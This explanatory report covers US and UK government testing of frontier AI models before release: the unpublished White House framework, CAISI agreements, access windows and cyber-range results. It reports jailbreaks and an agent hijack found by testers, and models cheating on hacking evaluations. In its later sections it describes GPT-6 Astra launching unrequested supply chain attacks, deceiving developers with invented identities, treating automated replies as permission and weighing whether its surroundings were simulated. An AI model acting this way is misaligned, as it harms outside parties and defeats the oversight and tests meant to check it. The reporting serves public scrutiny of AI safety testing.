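On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or confirm that one took place. Some companies volunteer the information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". His statement does not make clear what the testers found or whether the NSA designated the model.

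The fullest account of the documents comes from a lawsuit. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in August and sued on September 1. The first response was 132 pages long. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions.

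On October 30, 2026, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". As of early November, none of the framework's text was public. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold it.

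The index lists the FOIA exemption for national security among the government's grounds for withholding the framework. That exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. In August, Constantin described the framework as unclassified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Either officials have since classified at least part of the framework, or the August reports read too much into the order's wording.

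The index also lists messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", and the earliest is from June 25. If that description is accurate, officials were already treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework.

### What needs to stay secret

The government has good reasons to hide the benchmark. Hickok acknowledges that a foreign intelligence service with the tasks could work out which attacks American testers can and cannot detect. It could also use them to measure and improve its own models. Published test questions also tend to end up in training data, which inflates the scores of later models.

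Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* also defends keeping the framework private. It presents the review mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for both attack and defence, and argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It compares AI today to aviation in the 1920s, which had decades of accidents and rule-making ahead of it. Critics instead compare AI to medicines and cars, which governments don't approve by secret methods. The aviation comparison partly supports the critics, because engineers could learn from early crashes only if they could find out what had happened.

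Officials could still disclose the kind of skill that triggers a review, the evidence the NSA needs and how it reaches a decision, as De Mooy recommends. She points to export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations while its assessment methods stayed classified. The comparison is limited because a key's length is in the product's specification, while a model's hacking skill emerges only in testing. To address this, she proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, with classified tests to follow. She would have officials update the screen as the technology changes and reassess models that change materially after training.

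A public description of the skill would probably reveal little. Britain's institute already publishes how many steps its simulated attack has and how often models finish it. Developers could be tempted to keep their models just below a published threshold, but that is a weak objection to a voluntary scheme, because they can avoid review by not applying.

Developers may need a right of appeal even if they can walk away, because a company that depends on federal contracts or export licences may not feel free to do so. In a letter of August 3, five Democratic senators asked what appeal would be available, whether independent experts would take part and how officials would classify models as security risks, according to Campus Technology. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. De Mooy proposes giving the developer a written explanation, with only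 narrow redactions, and the right to appeal to a different authority.

An appeal would not correct the opposite mistake, in which the NSA wrongly decides that a dangerous model falls below the threshold. The developer would have no reason to appeal, and nobody else would know. The Federation of American Scientists worries about this kind of error because, on its reading, the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to check the work.

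One proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the models. These organisations do long-term research for the government, and include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the models' developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, though the proposal describes this as manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

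Those contracts are also the proposal's weak point, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The assessors would be more independent of OpenAI than of the agency whose work they were checking. They could still catch technical errors, but the public would have to trust their findings. De Mooy's proposal to publish annual unclassified figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes would help more with that problem. Congress could also use the figures to monitor the NSA's reviews without seeing the test tasks.

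## How developers give the government access before release

An American developer can give the government access to an unreleased model either by signing an agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, or by using the voluntary framework that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed under the June 2026 order. The agreements are older, and officials have said more about them publicly.

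### The CAISI agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Under the terms outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate the companies' models before and after public release, and the two sides do research together. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

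Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none at all. The finished product refuses many requests for help with an attack, so a low score could reflect either a lack of skill or a refusal. Testing without safeguards shows what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them. This version is more dangerous than the finished product, so it is important to store it securely.

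Under a single agreement, testers from any part of the government may examine a developer's model. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several agencies who regularly give CAISI feedback. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

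NIST's announcement gives little detail about how CAISI protects trade secrets and model files, except that the agreements support testing in classified environments. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets officials send in prompts, nobody in government can steal the model, but the developer may be able to read the prompts, which could reveal secret attack methods. If the developer hands over the weights, officials can test in private, but the developer has to trust the government to keep them secure. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

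The centre's position is insecure. No statute makes it permanent, although some lawmakers have drafted bills that would, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, even though he had given up his shares to take the post.

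### Access under the June 2026 order

Section 3(b) of the order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will copy the model or leak what they learn about it. The rules on use could matter just as much to a developer, because they might limit the NSA to testing a model or also let it use the model to break into foreign computers. The actual requirements are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders know them only from leaks.

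Companies reviewed the framework at the White House on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it provided for storing models in high-security environments, keeping detailed access logs, and limiting employees' access during the review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would partly close a gap in earlier proposals for AI oversight, which often overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models.

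Under a strict version of that rule, engineers couldn't open their own model for 30 days, so they couldn't finish its safeguards or fix the problems that testers found. David Sacks's argument that developers could do their other pre-release work during the review would no longer hold. The White House also reportedly agreed to let companies keep comparing versions of a model, which requires access. A rule that kept most staff out but let a small team continue working would fit these accounts better.

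Nolan also reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. A nearly finished model is closer to what attackers will eventually use, but testing it leaves the developer less time to make changes. It would also normally have its safeguards in place, and it is unclear whether officials expect a second copy without them, as CAISI often gets. Officials from several parts of the administration will run the review, with no single agency in charge.

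No public document explains how this review fits with CAISI's. NIST calls CAISI industry's primary contact in government for testing commercial AI, but Commerce has no guaranteed say in which models the order covers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. The two reviews could fit together if CAISI tested a model during development and the framework's reviewers examined the nearly finished version. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that some people in the industry still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

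### The 30-day window on a calendar

The order sets the government's access window at up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Public release can come much later. The example below uses invented dates for a developer that gives its partners six weeks with the model.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 8, 2027 | | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is a covered frontier model |
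| February 26 | | The NSA's director decides that it is |
| March 1 | 1 | The government gets access |
| March 1 to 30 | 1 to 30 | Officials test the model and agree on a list of partners with the developer |
| March 31 | 31 | The partners get the model |
| March 31 to May 11 | 31 to 72 | The partners look for flaws in their own software and repair them |
| May 12 | 73 | The developer releases the model to the public |

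The government sees this model 72 days before the public does. Many press accounts would give a much later date for government access because they count back from general release. CBS News reported access up to 30 days before companies release their models, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) put it at 30 days before public release. Counting back from May 12 gives April 12, when the partners would already have had the model for 12 days. That would be too late for officials to help choose the partners or to warn them about the model before they received it. The two readings give the same date only when a developer skips the partner stage, which the order allows.

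Thirty days is a maximum, so the developer could offer ten. The order also doesn't let officials approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. If testers find on day 28 that the safeguards fail easily, they can ask for a delay, but the framework still lets the developer send the model to its partners on March 31.

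Parts of the timetable are unclear. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's director to decide whether a model is covered, so the February stage could take three days or three months. It also ties the window to the developer's planned release date. If the developer postpones the partner stage by two weeks, it is unclear whether officials would keep their access for the extra time or have to stop on day 30. The phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, which would be a reason for it to keep the model after the window closes.

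The end point also affects how much time developers gained when the White House shortened the window. BGR treats both the May draft's 90 days and the signed order's 30 days as periods before release to partners. In the example, that moves the start of access from December 31 to March 1, so the developer gains 60 days. But Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026), which described a draft on May 20, put the period at 90 days or more before *public* release. Ninety days before the public release on May 12 is February 11, so moving the start to March 1 gives the developer only 18 more days.

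### Choosing the trusted partners

In the example, a bank on the list has 42 days to repair its systems before attackers can use the same model, while other banks get access on the same day as the attackers. Early access is also worth money because a security company can build the model into its products before its competitors can, and a software company can learn what the model does well.

The order directs agencies to design a framework in which developers "collaborate" with the government to select the partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't specify who decides if the two sides disagree. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. Its statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*,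 described a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording suggests that OpenAI drew up the list and officials saw it, but doesn't make clear whether officials could remove a name.

On security grounds, the best candidates for access are organisations whose repairs protect other people. When a browser's maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whereas a bank that fixes its internal software mainly protects itself and its customers. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, but they are a harder case because a hospital with one IT technician may not be able to do much with a hundred reports of flaws.

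Developers and officials also have a good reason to keep the list short, because each added partner raises the chance that an attacker gets to use the model. If, for illustration, each partner independently had a 1% chance of letting an attacker use it, the chance of at least one leak among n partners would be 1 − 0.99^n, or 11% for 12 partners, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. But a short list also makes each place more valuable and favouritism more tempting.

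The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and a party committee would be hard to justify as critical infrastructure. But almost any technology company could claim to meet the much looser test of "secure innovation". De Mooy notes that the government hasn't published the criteria for choosing the organisations that received early access over the summer. Without the criteria or the names, a company that was left out can't tell whether officials judged it unsuitable, favoured a rival or never considered it.

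Publishing the names would let attackers know which organisations had the model. Anthropic accepted that risk in April when it named Project Glasswing's launch partners. Publishing the criteria would be safer. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there is no good reason "to hide how the program works".

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) raises the possibility that the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This would most obviously affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests American models. Even as a trusted partner, the institute would have to wait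 for the American window to close, so in the example it would get the model on March 31 at the earliest.

### Which releases the government reviewed

Most of the public record comes from the companies. The table lists what they and the press have reported about six of the main 2026 releases.

| Release | Known government involvement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Officials worked with Anthropic on security after restricting both models in June | Forlini |
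| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the preview on June 26 | OpenAI's statement, quoted by the Center for American Progress |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave the government access before release | Google's statement of July 21, reported by Forlini |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI submitted the model for review | Sam Altman, reported by CBS News |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not established | |
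| Gemini 4 Argon | Not established | |

The documented work on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came after the restrictions, so it isn't evidence of a review before release. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 describes a briefing and doesn't mention tests. The preview lasted 13 days, until general release on July 9, and ended before officials finished the framework. The government's index lists a message about early access to "a covered model", dated June 25, the day before the preview began. The timing fits GPT-5.6 but doesn't prove that the NSA had designated it.

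Astra is the clearest case of a submission for review, but Altman didn't specify whether OpenAI used the framework, its CAISI agreement or both. He told Axios that working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important. The U.S. institute is now CAISI, so it may well have been involved.

Anthropic and Google both have agreements with CAISI, so CAISI has plausibly done some testing of Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, even if neither company says so. CAISI had counted more than 40 evaluations by May, which suggests that the government has tested far more models than the companies have announced.

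### Models that never enter the window

The window depends on a period when only the developer has the model. A developer that publishes the weights without approaching the government ends that period. Officials can then download and test the model without an agreement, but criminals and foreign intelligence services can download it the same day, so nobody can give hospitals or browser makers a head start. Anyone with enough skill can also train away the safeguards in their own copy.

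U.S. officials worry most about Chinese companies' open models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan describes as uncomfortably close to the best American ones. The voluntary framework gives these companies little reason to cooperate. American developers may submit their models to stay in the government's "good graces", a person familiar with the discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), but "China doesn't care about that." The framework also may not be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Officials are separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models, as a matter of access and government purchasing.

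A release from outside the framework can also shorten the head start that the framework gives its partners. If a Chinese company published an equally capable open model on April 10 in the example, attackers would have those capabilities 32 days before the American model's public release, and the partners' head start would shrink from 42 days to 10. Asking the American developer to hold its model back for longer wouldn't help. Officials could get the model to more defenders sooner, but they would have less time to test it first.

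American developers of open models could let officials test a model before publishing the weights. The framework deliberately excludes them, but The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering including them. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Avoiding a review could help these developers catch up with the leaders, but some would still rather be included because they fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

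## What government testers do and what developers learn from them

Some government tests measure what an AI model can do, for example whether it could break into a well-defended company network. Others check whether its safeguards hold when someone tries hard to get around them. In 2026, British testers also started testing whether a model would attack targets outside its assigned job when nobody was trying to misuse it.

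Government testers need different versions of a model depending on what they are testing. To measure the model's skill, they want the safeguards off, as in many of CAISI's tests. To test the safeguards, they need the product as customers will use it, including the filters on requests and answers and the monitoring that leads to account bans. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company gave government testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The unprotected versions also helped the testers judge how harmful an answer was.

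### Measuring what a model can do

The simplest tasks are short and separate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 of them to test hacking skill, in four tiers of difficulty, and reports the average share that a model solves. On the expert tier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Short tasks don't show whether a model can sustain an attack over many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks like the one with the 32-step attack.

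AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows networks, for office work, management and research. Their defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. The model starts on a computer with a network connection but no login, and the testers tell it only the goal. It has to take control of the research network, which it proves by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

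AISI planted a route to the goal in its earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to find one its designers didn't know about. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two models had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

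A score of 12 out of 12 fits any true success rate above about 76%. That is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, which for a perfect score is n/(n + z²), here 12/15.84. The two successful models' success rates were too close to separate, but the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 worth of tokens, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The result is harder to interpret because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, when they should first have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they could get in. The range also had no human defenders, and a competent security team would have had time to notice a run lasting 15 hours. AISI had turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation,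 and the network had none of the cloud services that most companies use.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI thinks the models can do more than it measured, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Its researchers have also found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears. CAISI tested one Chinese model on hacking tasks with a budget of 1 million "weighted" tokens, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million ordinary tokens. The units and tasks differ, but a tester with the smaller budget might miss capabilities that a patient attacker would find.

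In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A computer can check whether a model recovered a password, but a model that cheats can earn a score without having the skill. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave a simpler example in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If testers check only whether an agent booked the right flight, they miss any serious mistake it made on the way. Testers therefore need to examine the steps as well as the outcome, but nobody can read a record of 73 million tokens in full. AISI has released software that helps evaluators decide which parts of a long record to read.

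Testers also need to describe the test conditions when they report a score. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an assessment should disclose the system tested, the tools it had, how testers drew out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Without these details, a developer can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or the test.

### From a reported weakness to a repair

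NIST planned from its first agreements, in August 2024, to give developers feedback on possible safety improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the fullest public account of how that works on September 12, 2025, when each described its work with CAISI and AISI.

CAISI's specialists had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and attacked the released version in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the specialists found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. They then combined the flaws with a model weakness that let them hijack the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated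 the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

A conventional security team might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a team that knew only about AI might not have found them. The quick repair also shows the advantage of running a product on the developer's own servers. But customers already had the product when CAISI found the flaws, so an earlier attack test would have been better.

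AISI's work with OpenAI was longer and concerned biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes to its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the filters. OpenAI didn't say how long it took to fix these weaknesses or how many it had fully resolved, so the one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent doesn't show how quickly it fixed the others.

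Anthropic had both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some of this testing took place before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The most consequential finding was a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards rather than a trick that works on one request. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the underlying problem instead of blocking only that method. It did not publish how many weaknesses the testers found or how long the repairs took. It was still working on its response to another universal jailbreak, which the testers had recently found with an automated system.

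Both companies gave the testers help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and disabled the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. Anthropic shared documents about the design of its safeguards and let testers see the filters' scores as they worked. Some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for an outsider to find, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the danger to the public. But extra access helps testers find more weaknesses in a few weeks, while an attacker without it may have far longer to look.

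According to OpenAI, AISI thought the company's safeguards were substantially stronger after the testing. Toward the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. NIST (2025) also credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies. All of these organisations have a reason to present the partnership as a success, though the repeated attacks are better evidence than a single test would have been.

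In December 2025, the British government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A few hours of expert work is not much of an obstacle for a hostile state, but it would deter many other people, especially if they risked losing their accounts.

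Testing has to continue after a repair because a new model may bring back an old weakness. Developers describe some of this work in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. The card presents this as the combined result of testing by OpenAI and outsiders, so it doesn't show how much governments contributed.

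### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI had its own accident earlier in 2026, when some of the AI agents it was testing began acting against real people and organisations. The tests compared an old cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to the accident. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions. AISI also later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target relies on.

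Real attacks like these gave AISI the idea for a new evaluation. It gave GPT-6 Astra hard security challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, along with an internet connection that appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses to Astra's actions, so it never reached real systems outside the test. AISI ran the test before the model's public release and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

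GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Without being asked, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

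OpenAI's system card, published on September 3, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI's announcement came 25 days later. AISI may have changed the scenarios, the scoring or the selection of runs in between, so the difference between the two percentages isn't evidence of a trend. The card also reports that when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the behaviour appeared in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Much of the problem seems to have been that Astra treated unclear limits as permission. Even the lower rate would matter to a company running thousands of agents.

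Astra often asked the user for permission, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This makes asking for human permission a weaker safeguard, because a real company may also send automated replies to an agent working overnight.

The main reason to doubt the result is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nobody could be hurt, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. But in earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted. Because models can make this mistake, a model's belief that a target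 is fake offers little protection. AISI was running further experiments to study this.

OpenAI concluded from its own testing that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to behave as its developer intended. In one test, the company set very hard hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut in the equipment around them. Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra behaved worse than Sol. The results are compatible, because a model can leave the test equipment alone and still attack a stranger's software project. OpenAI warned that Astra's 0% result was limited evidence about other situations. But anyone who had read only the company's tests would have thought Astra, the newer model, was safer in a respect where AISI found it worse.

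OpenAI published AISI's early results in the card and released Astra the same day. The card's section on AISI's test lists findings and limitations but no fixes made in response. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a new system that could catch this kind of attack by monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI attributes that system to its experience using Astra internally. The 2025 posts are therefore better evidence that developers change their products because of government findings.

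### CAISI's published tests of Chinese models

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. On September 30, CAISI released its first such evaluation, of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

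The difference in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow hostile instructions that diverted them from the user's task. These figures can help a company choose which model to build on, but they are less useful for judging the danger from a skilled attacker, who can remove the safeguards from any open model.

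In May 2026, CAISI published a more carefully explained evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It had to combine results from nine benchmarks of different difficulty, and borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5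 would succeed about 93% of the time.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it had matched American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to select tests that suit a conclusion. Two of the tests used tasks that weren't public. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check its setup of the model. These precautions make its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, but the eight-month figure still depends on which subjects CAISI tested and how it weighted them. On hacking alone, AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese open model four to seven months behind the closed frontier models.

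These evaluations also bear on CAISI's independence, since American officials have an obvious interest in how American products compare with a rival's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That report found DeepSeek's models more expensive than comparable American ones. But CAISI's second report included a result that didn't suit Lutnick's message, finding DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

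### What governments know, and what they don't see

A company can hire hackers, chemists and biologists, but it can't hire people to use classified knowledge on its behalf. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because a developer that wants to filter out dangerous questions about them needs to know which questions are dangerous, and some of that information is classified. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's laboratories on a classifier for such conversations. It has since used the classifier on real Claude traffic, and it planned to share the approach with other developers.

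Outside testers, who can come from government or private organisations, also have no product to sell. OpenAI's card for Astra includes work by four private organisations. One of them, the security company Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Private testers' access depends on the developer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and considered its low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence, partly because the period was short. Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop using them. Companies can do the same to government testers under a voluntary agreement, but they might find it more awkward to turn away the NSA than a small contractor.

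Developers have records of how people use their products, which visiting testers generally lack. To test its new model, Astra, OpenAI had it continue 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of its coding tool. OpenAI found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government team can't run this kind of test unless the company supplies the records. It also can't easily test for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. AISI based its supply chain test on past incidents, and describes finding new types of failure as an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

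### CAISI's money, directors and silence

CAISI gets $10 million a year, which Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That implies the British institute gets about $80 million. Designing tests costs far more than running them. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would take about $2,000 in tokens, while designing a network can mean paying people for five months, and the result may be too hard for only one generation of models. With $10 million, CAISI can run existing tests on many models, but it will struggle to replace the tests as models outgrow them. It can share some of that work with AISI, as the two did in July 2026 when they jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

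The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lost the job within days in April 2026. News Ghana identified Chris Fall as director in May. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has since served as acting director alongside his main job. A vacancy makes it harder to recruit specialists whom the companies would pay much more, and developers face the possibility that the centre's priorities will change again under the next director.

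CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Its partners still publish some joint work, including Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, but CAISI has said nothing publicly about the models involved in that summer's cyberattacks. AISI, by contrast, published twelve posts from July 23 to October 26, 2026, including the results on Astra and an account of the accident in its testing. Developers may still receive CAISI's findings privately and repair the weaknesses, but customers, other governments and independent researchers learn nothing from private findings and can't check whether CAISI's methods are sound.

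In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a broader move to treat model safety as a national security matter decided in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He points to the choice of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the President's new Super Intelligence Force.

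Others think that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more attention and money, both of which it needs. Direct access to the White House might also give its testers influence over which models are chosen, which the June 2026 order doesn't give them. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI to lead federal testing, but it does so in the hope that a single national system will replace separate state rules.

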